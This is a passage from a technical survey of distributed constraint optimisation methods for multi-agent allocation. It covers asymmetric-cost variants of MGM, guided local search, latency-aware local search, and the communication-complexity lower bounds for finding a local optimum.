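Pearce and Tambe show that some problems reach these bounds exactly, so tighter bounds require more assumptions about the rewards. For a large group of unknown structure, the bounds guarantee almost nothing. They are also less informative about costs than about rewards. Suppose link costs run from 0 to 100, and a designer converts them to rewards by subtracting each from 100. If the best allocation on a ring has zero cost, a 2-optimal one may still have a cost of up to 67 per link.

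Another measure is the share of all allocations that a $k$-optimal one must equal or beat. For five agents with two states each, a 3-optimal allocation is at least as good as 81% of the 32 possibilities, or 91% if the agents form a chain. In a densely linked network, this share shrinks quickly as the group grows, because only a tiny part of all allocations lies within three changes of the 3-optimal one.

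### When the two ends count different costs

The agents at the two ends of a link may value the same outcome differently, as two people may with a meeting's time slot, and this is true of many links. Vidal's sensors and targets are an extreme case, since the sensor bears the running cost and the target gets the benefit. Grinshpoun and colleagues therefore let each end of a link have its own private cost. The agents still cooperate to minimise the sum of all costs, but an agent no longer knows how its changes affect its neighbours' costs.

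Their example has one link. The first agent chooses between a and b, the second between x and y.

| First agent | Second agent | Cost to first | Cost to second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| a | y | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| b | y | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| b | x | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Suppose the agents use MGM and start at (a, x). The second agent switches to y, which lowers its own cost from 4 to 1. The first then switches to b, which lowers its own cost by 1 but raises the total from 7 to 13. The second goes back to x, the first goes back to a, and the cycle starts again. Only one agent can gain by moving at each step, so comparing gains never prevents a move. The total averages 9 over the cycle, the same as if the agents chose at random.

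Agents can also stop at a poor solution. Suppose two nearby transmitters each choose between low and high power. High power improves a transmitter's own signal but interferes with the other's.

| First transmitter | Second transmitter | Cost to first | Cost to second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | High | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| High | Low | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| High | High | 2 | 2 | 4 |

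Each transmitter lowers its own cost by 1 when it switches to high power, whatever the other does. MGM therefore always ends with both on high, which gives the worst total. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The state is stable, but it isn't a local optimum, because either transmitter could lower the total to 3 by switching back to low power, which would raise its own cost by 1.

The simplest solution is for the two agents on each link to tell each other all their costs and use the sums. This makes the costs symmetric again and restores MGM's guarantee. In a network of 200 agents with 10 neighbours and 10 states each, it takes 2,000 messages, each containing 100 numbers. That is half as many messages as a single round of MGM, but Grinshpoun and colleagues avoid this solution because it reveals all the agents' private preferences.

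An older approach gives each agent a copy of every neighbour's variable and adds a large penalty if a copy differs from the original. This keeps costs private, but hill-climbing no longer works, because changing any one variable makes it differ from its copy. In the example with a, b, x and y, a penalty of 50 makes all four allocations local optima, including the one with a total of 13.

### Asking neighbours or handing them the cost

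Grinshpoun and colleagues propose three methods that reveal only some of the costs. In Asymmetric Coordinated Local Search (ACLS), an agent picks a change that would lower its own cost and proposes it to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with what its own cost would be after the change. The agent adds these costs to its own, using a weight that sets how much it cooperates, and if the combined cost would fall, it makes the change with some probability. States, proposals and replies each take 2,000 messages per round in the example network, so ACLS uses 6,000. At (a, x), the second agent proposes y and learns that the total would stay at 7, so it doesn't move.

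Minimal Constraint Sharing MGM (MCS-MGM) lets agents move first and deals with any harm afterwards. If a neighbour's move raises an agent's cost by more than the saving the neighbour announced, the agent transfers its cost for that combination of states to the neighbour. The neighbour adds it to its own cost, and the agent counts zero for that combination from then on. Starting from (a, x), the second agent moves to y, which lowers its cost by 3 and raises the first agent's by 3. The increase isn't more than the saving, so the first agent transfers nothing. The first agent then moves to b, which lowers its cost by 1 but raises the second agent's by 7, so the second agent transfers its cost of 8. The first agent now counts 13 for b and 6 for a, so it moves back to a. The agents settle at (a, y) with a total cost of 7, after one round at 13.

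Guaranteed Convergence Asymmetric MGM (GCA-MGM) changes one line, so that an agent hands over its cost whenever a neighbour's move increases that cost at all. In this example, the first agent hands over its cost of 6 after the move to y. The second agent goes back to x, receives a further cost of 3, and then counts 7 for either choice. The total stays at 7 throughout, but the agents reveal two private numbers instead of one. In the larger network, both methods use MGM's 4,000 messages per round plus one for each cost that an agent hands over, so at most 6,000.

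### Does GCA-MGM always stop at a local optimum?

Grinshpoun and colleagues prove that GCA-MGM always terminates. Whenever a move raises a neighbour's cost, the neighbour transfers that cost to the agent that moved. The same move can't raise the neighbour's cost again, so each harmful move happens at most once. Because there are finitely many combinations of states, the harmful moves eventually end, after which the method behaves like ordinary MGM and stops.

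An agent that has received a cost can hand it back if its neighbour later moves into the same combination. With two agents this isn't a problem, because an agent that has just handed over its cost counts zero and has no reason to move. With more agents, the same agent may still move because of its other links, and the proof, which is only a few lines long, doesn't deal with that case.

Grinshpoun and colleagues also state that GCA-MGM stops at a local optimum, but the argument shows only that it stops. If both transmitters start on high power, neither can gain by switching, so neither moves or hands over any costs. The total stays at 4, although either could lower it to 3 by switching. MCS-MGM has the same problem, and so does ACLS, whose agents propose only changes that lower their own costs. None of the three methods looks for moves that hurt one agent and help the group, though all can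 prevent or reverse moves that do the opposite. The result therefore depends on where the search starts. If both transmitters start on low power, MCS-MGM and GCA-MGM bring them back there after each attempt to switch to high. MGM-2 can also get them from high to low, since the joint move saves each of them 1.

### What agents gain by revealing costs

Grinshpoun and colleagues tested these methods on networks of 200 agents with 10 states each. They used three types of problem, generated 500 instances of each, and ran every method for 200 rounds.

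In the first type, agents had about 10 neighbours, and each objected to 70% of the possible combinations on a link, so 91% of the combinations were unacceptable to at least one of the two agents. In the other two types, an agent's cost for a combination was zero with probability 0.35 and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. One of these used random networks with about five neighbours per agent, and the other scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links.

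MCS-MGM found the lowest totals on all three types of problem. GCA-MGM did better than MGM-2 on the random networks and about equally well on the scale-free ones. ACLS settled fastest but did worse than MCS-MGM and GCA-MGM, except on the first type of problem, where it matched GCA-MGM. DSA did worse than MGM, although it usually does better when costs are symmetric. One likely reason is that a DSA agent may move whenever it sees a gain for itself, while an MGM agent often has to wait, so DSA agents make more moves that hurt their neighbours. MGM-2 lost its guarantee as well, because a pair's move can hurt the neighbours of both partners, and different pairs can then undo one another's moves indefinitely.

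GCA-MGM is guaranteed to stop, but this didn't improve its results. MCS-MGM has no such guarantee, yet it also settled quickly and reached lower totals. It lets some harmful moves stand, which may help the group get past poor local optima, as accepting losses helped Vidal's task traders do.

The methods differed more in how much of their private costs agents revealed. MGM-2 agents revealed most of theirs, because every offer lists several possible changes and the cost of each, and they kept revealing more throughout the 200 rounds. ACLS, MCS-MGM and GCA-MGM agents revealed a very small share in the first few rounds and almost nothing after that, so settling quickly protects privacy as well as saving messages.

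These experiments don't show how much the group loses by keeping costs private, because they don't compare the three methods with MGM after full disclosure. Grinshpoun and colleagues tested full disclosure only with complete search, which was practical only for small groups. With 10 agents, keeping costs private during that search took nearly ten times as many messages as full disclosure, but only 30 to 40% more computation.

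Even then, the agents revealed much of the information during the search. In one test, Grinshpoun and colleagues stopped the search as soon as any agent had learned more than a set share of the others' private costs. On the easier problems, the agents still found the best allocation with a limit of 60%, and the average loss of privacy was only about 10%. On the harder ones, some agent usually had to learn all of the others' costs.

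### Penalties for poor local optima

Agents with symmetric costs still get stuck in local optima, and organising larger groups of agents to move together takes many messages. Guided local search changes the costs instead. When the agents can't improve the allocation, they add penalties to the links that look bad until the current allocation no longer seems like a local optimum.

For the two servers from the opening examples, the totals of 6, 3, 3 and 10 correspond to costs of 4, 7, 7 and 0. At (X, X), neither server will switch alone, because that would raise the cost from 4 to 7. If a penalty doubles the cost of (X, X) to 8, either server can lower the cost to 7 by switching. The other then follows, and they reach (Y, Y) at a cost of 0 without having to form a pair.

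The Generalized Distributed Breakout Algorithm (GDBA) already used penalties of this kind, but Deng, Wang and An (2025), in *GDBA Revisited*, find that it often does worse than plain DSA. On random problems, its agents penalised nearly every link in most rounds, so the penalties rose everywhere and hardly changed which states looked best. The penalties never went down, and because each agent set its own, the two agents on a link could assign it different costs. This made a symmetric problem asymmetric, so stable states need not be local optima.

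Deng and colleagues' method, Distributed Guided Local Search (DGLS), has a remedy for each of these faults. An agent penalises a link with probability

$$\eta = \frac{f - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

where $f$ is the link's current cost and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest it can have. A link at its lowest cost never receives a penalty. At (X, X) the probability is 4/7 for each server, and at (Y, Y) it is zero. Penalties also shrink by a factor $\gamma$ before agents add to them. Since an agent adds at most 1 per round, a penalty never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Finally, an agent that penalises a link tells the agent at the other end, so both always count the same cost.

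The limit on penalties can be too low to make servers move. In one version, agents add the penalty to the cost instead of multiplying the cost by it. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the cost of (X, X) never rises above 6, so the two servers stay there, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ they can leave.

DGLS agents exchange states and gains as in MGM, and the two agents on a penalised link each send at most one extra message across it. That makes 4,000 to 6,000 messages a round in the network of 200 agents. Deng and colleagues tested DGLS mostly on problems with about 100 agents and ran each search for 1,000 rounds. The strongest algorithm they compared it with was Damped Max-sum, in which agents send each other cost estimates for every possible state and smooth these estimates over time.

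| Problem | How much lower the cost was with DGLS than with Damped Max-sum |
|---|---|
| Random and scale-free networks | About equal or slightly lower |
| Square grids | 3.8 to 6.0% |
| Meeting scheduling | 5.5 to 9.5% |
| Weighted graph colouring | 61 to 66% |

DGLS also beat DSA, MGM-2 and GDBA. When Deng and colleagues removed parts of DGLS one at a time in tests on sparse random networks, they found that the rule for choosing which links to penalise mattered most. The additional messages, which keep the two ends of a link in agreement, brought a smaller but consistent gain.

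The costs in these comparisons are the lowest each search had reached so far. The penalties keep driving the group out of good allocations as well as bad ones, so it has to be able to return to the best one it found. No agent sees the total cost, so the agents would need more messages to identify that allocation, and the count of 4,000 to 6,000 messages doesn't include these.

### Leaving out the agents that have no conflict

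In all these methods, agents keep exchanging messages even if nothing is wrong in their part of the network. *Dynamic Conflict Clustering with Lightweight Learning and Strategic Repair* describes a method in which only agents with a conflict take part. It is for problems like choosing radio channels, where the aim is to remove every conflict. Linked agents in conflict form a cluster, led by the member with the fewest conflicts. The leader asks the member with the most conflicts to propose a change. If the change would cause a conflict with another cluster, the leader postpones it and contacts that cluster's leader. A cluster that gets stuck restarts from new states and avoids those it has recently tried.

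The tests used 72 graph-colouring problems with 20 to 100 agents, all of which had a solution.

| Method | Problems solved | Median number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict clusters | 61.1% | 765 |
| DSA | 35.6% | 36,440 |
| MGM | 0.8% | 71,960 |

MGM did poorly because it never leaves a local optimum, even though its total never gets worse. DSA used half as many messages and solved far more problems. The clusters did best overall, but they solved none of the 100-agent problems outside the sparsest group.

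The clusters used 48 times fewer messages than DSA, but part of this difference comes from DSA agents sending messages when they had no conflict. Typically, between a quarter and a half of the agents were in conflict at any time, so DSA's count would fall by a factor of two to four if the others stopped sending. Another part comes from when the searches stopped. The cluster method stopped as soon as it had solved a problem, while the DSA agents typically kept sending for all 150 rounds, even on small problems that they usually solved.

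The count for the clusters also seems to leave some messages out. In one demonstration, three agents in a chain start with the same colour, and the count is four messages: a request, a proposal, an acceptance and a report of the new colour. But the agents must first learn their neighbours' colours, which would itself take four messages, and then agree on a leader. The study warns that the counts for the different methods are not strictly comparable. Leaving out agents without conflicts probably does save messages, but a fair measurement would have to include the messages agents need to find out who is in conflict.

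## Service providers and requesters when messages are late or lost

An agent with symmetric costs can work out how its move affects a neighbour, because it knows the costs on the link they share. An ambulance can't do this for a disaster site, since only people at the site know how many are injured and how badly. Lavie, Caspi and colleagues therefore propose a model in which the sites are agents too (*Ask and You Shall be Served*, 2023).

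### Rescue units and disaster sites

The model has service providers, such as ambulances, and service requesters, such as disaster sites. They correspond to Vidal's servers and consumers. A provider exchanges messages only with requesters that need one of its skills, and providers never contact one another.

For each of a provider's skills, the model specifies a workload, which is how much of the service it can supply, and how long the work takes. For each skill a requester needs, the model specifies the workload required, the ideal number of providers working at once, the most utility the requester can get and a latest completion time. A provider's state is its schedule, an ordered list of entries of the form

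$$\langle \text{requester},\ \text{skill},\ \text{workload},\ \text{start time} \rangle$$

If $\sigma$ stands for all the schedules together and there are $m$ requesters, the global utility is

$$U(\sigma) = F(U_1(\sigma), \ldots, U_m(\sigma))$$

where $F$ combines the requesters' utilities, for example by adding them up. A requester's utility falls the longer it waits. It also depends on how much of the work the providers do and how many of them work together.

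Vidal's sensors serve every target in a sector at once and never run out of service, whereas an ambulance has limited room and has to decide whom to serve first. Vidal also includes a cost for running a sensor, but this model counts only the requesters' utilities. It can also directly represent a job that needs two providers by giving a single provider no effect. Vidal's printed formula fails to represent such a job.

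### Auctions and matching

In Repeated Parallel Auctions (RPA), the first of Lavie and colleagues' two methods, every provider tells each site how much work it can do there and how soon it can start. Each site picks the best offers until they cover its needs, and sends those providers bids stating the utility it expects. A provider fills its schedule from the highest bid down, stops at the first request it can't meet, and sends revised offers to the remaining sites, which starts the next round.

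Suppose two ambulances can each carry one casualty, and two sites have one casualty each. A rescue is worth 30 minus the number of minutes the casualty waits.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance A | 25 | 24 |
| Ambulance B | 24 | 2 |

Both sites request ambulance A. A accepts Site 1, whose bid is higher by 1, and Site 2 has to take ambulance B, for a total of 27. Sending A to Site 2 and B to Site 1 would give 48, but neither ambulance can raise the total by changing alone, so the group is stuck at a local optimum. The bids show A what each site would gain from it, but not how much worse off each site would be with B.

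If every provider shares one skill with every site, 20 providers and 5 sites send 100 offers and at most 100 bids a round, or up to 200 messages in total. The providers would need 380 messages to report to one another. But with 10 sites the auction can take up to 400, so the model doesn't always save messages. Its main benefit is that providers need to know much less.

Lavie and colleagues prove that RPA settles within $2|SP|^2|S|^2$ rounds if sites bid more for earlier starts, where $|SP|$ is the number of providers and $|S|$ the number of skills. For 20 providers and three skills, that is 7,200 rounds. But the proof counts only one service per provider and skill. If an ambulance can evacuate people from several sites, the count should also include the sites, which makes the bound larger.

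Their second method, Distributed Simulated Repeated Matching (DSRM), steps through the planned rescue in simulated time. At each point, sites and providers rank each other by bid and run a version of the Gale–Shapley procedure, which matches them so that no site and provider would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The agents then advance the clock to when the next provider finishes and match again. In the example, this also gives 27 because A and Site 1 rank each other first.

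Lavie and colleagues tried two kinds of bid in DSRM. With simple bids, a site offers each provider what that provider would be worth if no other came. With truncated bids, a site bids only for as many providers as it wants, choosing those that can start earliest. It offers each one its marginal utility given the providers that arrive before it.

The tests used groups of 20 and 40 providers, with two or four providers per site, and results were averaged over 50 simulated problems. DSRM with truncated bids always reached the highest utility. RPA settled sooner, but at a lower utility. With 40 providers, DSRM with simple bids did worse than a single round of matching, because providers kept leaving one site for a higher bid from another and wasted the time they had spent. Marginal bids can make all of Vidal's sensors turn to the same target, but here the matching limits how many providers each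 site receives.

### How much the providers need to know

Lavie and colleagues also compared DSRM with DSA, in which providers choose for themselves and need to know the sites' utilities and one another's choices. They withheld part of this information at random and looked for the point where DSA overtook DSRM with truncated bids.

| Providers per site | Information partly withheld | DSA does better if providers know |
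|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sites' utilities | More than 75% |
| 4 (20 providers) | Other providers' choices | More than 75% |
| 4 (40 providers) | Other providers' choices | More than 50% |
| 2 | Either | Never, even with 100% |

Well-informed providers can therefore do better without bids, but only when each site has many of them. The comparison doesn't show which method sends fewer messages, because Lavie and colleagues measured the search by time. They counted the steps in the longest chain of calculations that agents had to carry out one after another. Most of the studies below use the same measure.

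### Gains calculated from old values

All these methods assume that messages arrive immediately. Suppose two fire engines are both at Site 1. The group gets 5 if at least one engine is at Site 1 and another 4 if at least one is at Site 2, so the total is 5. The first engine moves to Site 2, and the total rises to 9. The message reporting this move is late, so the second engine's information still places both engines at Site 1. It calculates the same gain of 4 and moves as well, and the total falls to 4.

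The engines didn't move at the same moment, so taking turns is not enough. The second engine also has to wait for information about what the first one did.

*Communication-Aware Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh, 2022) adds late and lost messages to the standard model of agents on a network. Each link $e$ has its own function $td_e$ that gives the delay of each message, and its own probability $pl_e$ that a message never arrives. The delay can be random. Messages can overtake one another, so an agent may replace a neighbour's new state with an older one unless the messages are numbered.

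In methods like MGM, every agent waits for messages from all its neighbours in each exchange to avoid acting on old values, so each exchange takes as long as the slowest message. If delays are spread evenly between zero and one second, a message takes half a second on average, but the slowest of ten takes an average of 10/11 of a second. MGM needs two exchanges per round, so an agent with ten neighbours waits at least 1.8 seconds per round on average.

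Lost messages are worse than late ones, because an agent waiting for a lost message will wait forever. In the network of 200 agents with 10 neighbours each, one exchange takes 2,000 messages. If 1% of messages are lost, the chance that all 2,000 arrive is about two in a billion.

In *An Investigation of Distributed Constraint Optimization with Non-Responding Agents*, Matsui measured the damage from lost messages in a simulation with 50 agents and 150 links. Agents with a bad connection lost half their messages. The table gives the average utility MGM reached within 100 simulator cycles.

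| What agents do about missing messages | Agents with a bad connection | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (No messages are lost) | 0 | 1,072.7 |
| Wait, with each message sent once | 1 | 855.9 |
| Wait, with each message sent 5 times | 1 | 1,021.1 |
| Wait, with each message sent 10 times | 1 | 977.1 |
| Ignore silent neighbours permanently | 25 | 1,041.4 |
| Ignore their gains but accept news of their states | 25 | 1,075.4 |
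| Let them rejoin | 25 | 1,075.9 |

A single bad connection stopped the whole group almost immediately. Sending each message five times helped a great deal, but sending it ten times took up so much of the available time that the result was worse. When agents stopped waiting for silent neighbours, the group did much better, even with half its members on bad connections. In the last three rows, agents assume that a neighbour whose state is unknown is in the best possible state. Assuming the worst, or relying on the last known state, gave slightly lower totals on these problems. When agents carry on without waiting, MGM's guarantee no longer holds, and the total can fall during the search.

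### Taking turns by colour

Rachmut and colleagues' Latency-Aware Monotonic Distributed Local Search (LAMDLS) keeps the guarantee when messages are delayed. The agents first choose numbered "colours" so that no two neighbours share one. An agent whose index is lower than all its neighbours' takes colour 1. Any other agent waits until its lower-index neighbours have chosen, then takes the lowest colour that none of them has. If agents 1, 2 and 3 form a chain in that order, agents 1 and 3 take colour 1 and agent 2 takes colour 2.

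The colours then set the order of moves. An agent takes its $k$-th turn once its neighbours with lower colours have taken $k$ turns and those with higher colours have taken $k-1$. It picks its best state and sends that state and its turn count to its neighbours, even if the state hasn't changed. Neighbours never move at the same time, and each agent knows its neighbours' current states when it moves. If the two agents on every link assign it the same cost, the total cost therefore never rises, and the group stops at a local optimum, as with MGM.

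Agents that take turns by colour don't need to compare gains. In the network of 200 agents, choosing colours takes 2,000 messages at the start, and each full cycle of turns takes another 2,000. A round of MGM takes 4,000 messages, and only some of the agents can move in each round.

The drawback is that a cycle can involve as many consecutive delays as there are colours. In tests with 50 agents, Rachmut and colleagues needed about 7 colours when each agent had about 10 neighbours, and about 18 colours when each had about 34. LAMDLS settled sooner than MGM on the sparser networks but not on the denser ones. Delays didn't change the quality of either method's final allocation, and LAMDLS's allocations were at least about as good as MGM's.

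LAMDLS still gets stuck if a message is lost. Rachmut and colleagues suggest sending several copies of each message. If one message in ten is lost, all six copies of a message are lost only once in a million times, but the group then sends six times as many messages.

### Pairs without a search for partners

In 2024, Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh extended the method to pairs in LAMDLS-2. An agent offers to move jointly with a neighbour whose colour is exactly one higher than its own, and the neighbour works out the best joint change, as in MGM-2. After each cycle, the agents draw random numbers and choose new colours in the order of those numbers, so every pair of neighbours eventually gets a chance to move jointly. The search therefore ends at a 2-optimal allocation, as MGM-2 does.

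LAMDLS-2 needs messages to choose new colours in each cycle. In the network of 200 agents, a cycle takes 6,000 messages (2,000 each for random numbers, colours and new states), plus the offers and replies. A round of MGM-2 takes at most 4,600. But every agent gets a turn in each LAMDLS-2 cycle, and on sparse random networks LAMDLS-2 used fewer messages than MGM-2 over the whole search and left agents idle for less time.

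Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh ran LAMDLS-2 and MGM-2 on 100 problems of each type, with 50 agents and delays of up to 10,000 calculation steps. On dense networks, LAMDLS-2 settled sooner with the longest delays than MGM-2 did with none. The two reached similar total costs on random and scale-free networks (p between 0.48 and 0.84). On graph colouring, LAMDLS-2 reached lower costs (p = 0.005), and the two were about equally fast without delays.

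### When delay improves the result

Agents can also stop waiting and recalculate whenever a message arrives, using the last state they received from each neighbour. They will sometimes make harmful moves, as the second fire engine did, but such a move can also get the group out of a local optimum.

A late message can help the two servers from the opening examples reach a higher total. Their total is 6 when both offer X, 3 when they differ and 10 when both offer Y. Suppose they start at (X, Y) and the second server switches to X, which raises the total from 3 to 6. If its message arrives promptly, they stay at 6. If the message is late, the first server still believes that the second offers Y, so it switches to Y, expecting a total of 10, but the total falls back to 3. If the second server hears about this switch before the first discovers its mistake, it switches to Y too, and the total rises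 to 10.

In *Latency-Aware Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh (2021) found that delays usually helped DSA and MGM when agents didn't wait for messages. The best length of delay depended on the problem, and the longest delays, up to 1,500 calculation steps, sometimes made results worse. In the 2022 tests, with delays of up to 5,000 steps, agents that didn't wait still found better allocations than agents that did. Those searches also ran longer, which may have given the agents more time to recover from bad moves.

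In a 2022 study, numbering the messages so that agents could ignore outdated ones made the final results worse. This supports the explanation that the mistakes caused by outdated messages were useful, as does the finding that delays did not help a version of DSA that already explores a lot.

Lost messages improved results on dense random networks, made little difference on sparse ones, and led to worse results on graph colouring.

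Delay also affects which switching probability works best in DSA. Suppose two neighbours both see an improvement and each switches with probability 0.7. In an ordinary round, the probability that both switch is 0.49. If each receives three messages in quick succession and reconsiders after every one, the probability that both switch at least once rises to 0.95. This is consistent with Rachmut and colleagues' finding that lower switching probabilities worked better when many messages arrived close together after long delays.

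The better results require more messages. Rachmut and colleagues counted messages in 2021 and found that DSA and MGM sent the most when agents didn't wait, because agents kept responding to one another's messages. An early version of LAMDLS sent the fewest.

### Keeping the best allocation

An "anytime" mechanism lets a group of agents return to the best allocation it has found if its search leads to a worse one, even though no agent sees the total cost.

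When agents work in rounds, they can arrange themselves in a tree. The agents at the bottom send their costs for the round to the agents above them, which add their own and pass on the sum. The agent at the top compares the total with the best so far and, if the new total is better, notifies the agents below. In a tree with $h$ levels of links, this takes $2h$ rounds, so each agent has to store its states from the last $2h$ rounds. Finding the best of $m$ rounds takes $m + 4h$ rounds, including the time to build the tree. With $h = 4$, a search of 1,000 rounds needs only 16 more. The costs can travel in messages the agents already send, so the agents send longer messages but few extra ones.

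Without shared rounds, agents can't tell which costs belong to the same moment. Rachmut and colleagues therefore have each agent send up the states it believes its neighbours are in, along with the cost. The agents above combine only reports that agree. This can miss good allocations, because if one agent switches and its neighbour also switches before hearing about it, the neighbour never reports the allocation in between.

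Storing every report can take an exponential amount of memory. But when Rachmut and colleagues limited each agent to 100 reports, the results were about as good, and when messages were delayed, the agents found good allocations sooner because they had fewer reports to compare. The mechanism produced better allocations than the ones the agents held at the end, though an observer who could see every agent would have found better ones still.

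### When time matters more than messages

A method that sends more messages can still finish sooner, depending on the network. In the network of 200 agents, reporting to everyone takes 39,800 messages in one exchange, and a round of MGM takes 4,000 messages in two exchanges. If every message takes a second regardless of traffic, reporting to everyone takes one second and the round of MGM takes two. If all agents share a channel that carries 1,000 messages a second, reporting to everyone takes about 40 seconds and the round of MGM takes 4.

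The number of exchanges therefore matters most when delays are long and don't depend on traffic. On a busy shared channel, sending fewer messages also saves time. Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh tested this case in 2024 by making delays grow with the number of messages in transit. MGM-2 slowed considerably, but LAMDLS-2 was barely affected.

Waiting does more harm if the situation gets worse in the meantime. If the total value falls by 1 for each minute of negotiation, a search that takes five minutes longer has to find an allocation worth at least 5 more to make up for the delay, however few messages it sends.

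In *Asynchronous Communication Aware Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, Rachmut, Nelke and Zivan included this cost in simulations of rescue-type tasks that appear over time. Rescue units bid for tasks, and each task divides its work among the units in proportion to their bids. Each unit then divides its next bids in proportion to the utility it would get from each task. In the older version of this method, agents wait for all their messages, so a single lost message stops them. In the new version, agents recalculate after every message, and they reached similar utility even when only 10% of messages arrived. The new version was slower when communication was nearly perfect, because every message triggered calculations and further messages.

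Rachmut and colleagues also compared the new version with a central computer that receives reports from the units and sends back schedules. The computer did slightly better when it was close to the units, since it needed few messages. When it was far away and messages were slow, its instructions arrived too late, and the units did much better by negotiating among themselves.

When messages were lost, negotiation worked better than central assignment even with the central computer in the middle of the map, because the computer never assigned anyone to tasks whose reports had gone missing. This result probably overstates negotiation's advantage. Units that negotiate keep sending updated bids, so later messages make up for lost ones, but a central system could get some of the same protection if units repeated each report until the computer confirmed it.

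## Two parties searching for a local optimum: how much communication is unavoidable

The message counts so far are for particular methods, and a better method might need fewer messages. In *The Communication Complexity of Local Search*, Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan (2018) prove a lower bound on communication that applies to every method. They study two parties, Alice and Bob, who each know one part of the utility of every allocation and want to find a local optimum of the summed utility together.

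### Counting bits

The communication complexity of a problem is the fewest bits that any protocol must exchange in the worst case. A protocol specifies what each party sends, given what it knows and has received so far. The two parties, Alice and Bob, can compute for as long as they like, because only the bits they exchange count. In a randomised protocol they may also toss coins and fail with a small probability. Sharing coin tosses instead of tossing separately saves at most a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size, as *Chasing Submodular Objectives, and Submodular Maximization via Cutting Planes* (2025) explains.

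Here is a tiny case with two agents, each in state 0 or 1.

| Allocation | Alice's part | Bob's part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Alice alone would choose (0, 0) and Bob (1, 1), but the only local optimum of the sum is (0, 1). In a larger group, Alice's term in the sum could be the total utility of half the agents, and Bob's that of the other half. Alice and Bob can run any protocol for the whole group by each simulating one half. The group therefore needs at least as many bits as the two of them do.

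The problem is difficult because Alice and Bob each know only part of every allocation's utility. If Alice knew the full utility of half the allocations and Bob that of the rest, each could name the best one they knew, and the better of the two would be the best overall.

### The square-root limit

With $n$ two-state agents there are $N = 2^n$ allocations. Mathematicians call this landscape a hypercube when neighbours differ in one agent's state. Babichenko and colleagues prove that finding a local optimum on it takes

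$$\Omega(\sqrt{N}) = \Omega(2^{n/2})$$

bits, even with randomness. The symbol $\Omega$ means at least a fixed constant times this number once $n$ is large. The table leaves the constant out.

| Agents | Allocations | Bits to find a local optimum | Numbers Alice sends to check one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1,000 | 21 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 million | 41 |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.1 billion | 61 |
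| 80 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 1.1 trillion | 81 |

Checking a proposed local optimum takes much less communication than finding one, as the last column shows. Alice sends her utility for the allocation and each of its $n$ neighbours, and Bob adds his own and replies yes or no. For 40 agents and 40-bit numbers, that takes 1,641 bits. The communication needed to find a local optimum doubles with every two agents added.

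The hard cases in the proof need 111 agents on top of those that make the search long, and this constant matters for small groups. For 153 agents, the proof gives a lower bound of order $2^{21}$ bits, not $2^{76}$. The theorem shows how fast the required communication grows with the number of agents, but it doesn't establish that 40 agents need a million bits.

A method David Aldous published in 1983 comes close to the limit. *The Query Complexity of Local Search in Rounds on General Graphs* (Brânzei, Panageas and Paparas, 2026) describes how the searcher looks at $\ell$ random allocations and climbs from the best of them, always taking the largest gain. On average only about $N/\ell$ allocations are better than that starting point, so the climb takes at most about $N/\ell$ steps. Each step requires looking at $n$ neighbours, so the total is about $\ell + nN/\ell$, which is smallest when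 $\ell = \sqrt{nN}$.

For 40 agents, $\ell$ is about 6.6 million, and the climb takes at most about 166,000 steps on average. Alice sends Bob one number for each allocation they look at, or about 13 million in all, instead of her full list of 1.1 trillion. This total exceeds the lower limit by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ times the length of one number, which is small compared with $2^{n/2}$, so Babichenko and colleagues call their limit optimal.

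### How the proof works

Alice and Bob could send summaries of everything they know instead of examining allocations one at a time, so a proof that they must communicate a lot has to cover such protocols too. Babichenko and colleagues do this by showing that a local search protocol that used little communication would also solve a problem that Göös and Pitassi had already proved requires a lot.

That problem is a pebbling game on a network of points joined by arrows, where each point is either true or false. Points with no incoming arrows are true, and those with no outgoing arrows are false. The task is to find a false point whose predecessors are all true. For each point, Alice has a list of three truth values, and Bob knows which one counts.

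The proof first turns this game into a search with vetoes. Every point becomes three places, one for each of Alice's values, and Bob vetoes the two that don't count. Alice gives each place a height, which is greater for points nearer the start of the arrows and much greater for false points. The proof also adds a link from each starting point to an end point. The solutions of the game are then exactly the permitted places with no higher permitted neighbour.

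Next, Babichenko and colleagues fit this network into the hypercube. Each place becomes an allocation, and each link becomes a path of single-agent changes. Bob vetoes every allocation off the paths, and heights change steadily along them, so no new peaks appear. The additional agents keep the paths far enough apart to prevent shortcuts.

The last step replaces the vetoes with utilities. Bob's utility is zero for permitted allocations. For vetoed allocations, it is a penalty that outweighs anything Alice could gain and grows with the distance from one chosen permitted allocation. A step from any vetoed allocation towards the chosen one raises the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, so no vetoed allocation is a local optimum. The local optima of the sum are therefore the solutions of the search with vetoes, and finding one solves the pebbling game.

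### When every agent's gain is a common gain

One might hope that the search gets easier when the agents' interests are aligned. In an exact potential game, each agent's own gain from a change equals the change in one common function $\phi$:

$$U_i(a') - U_i(a) = \phi(a') - \phi(a)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are any two allocations that differ only in the state of agent $i$, whose utility is $U_i$. The networks whose links cost the same to both ends are an example. Agents that take turns always reach a stable state, as in global hill-climbing.

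Suppose there are $2n$ agents with two states each, and Alice knows the utilities of half of them while Bob knows the utilities of the other half. Babichenko and colleagues prove that Alice and Bob may need to exchange $2^{\Omega(n)}$ bits to find a stable state, which is exponential in the number of agents.

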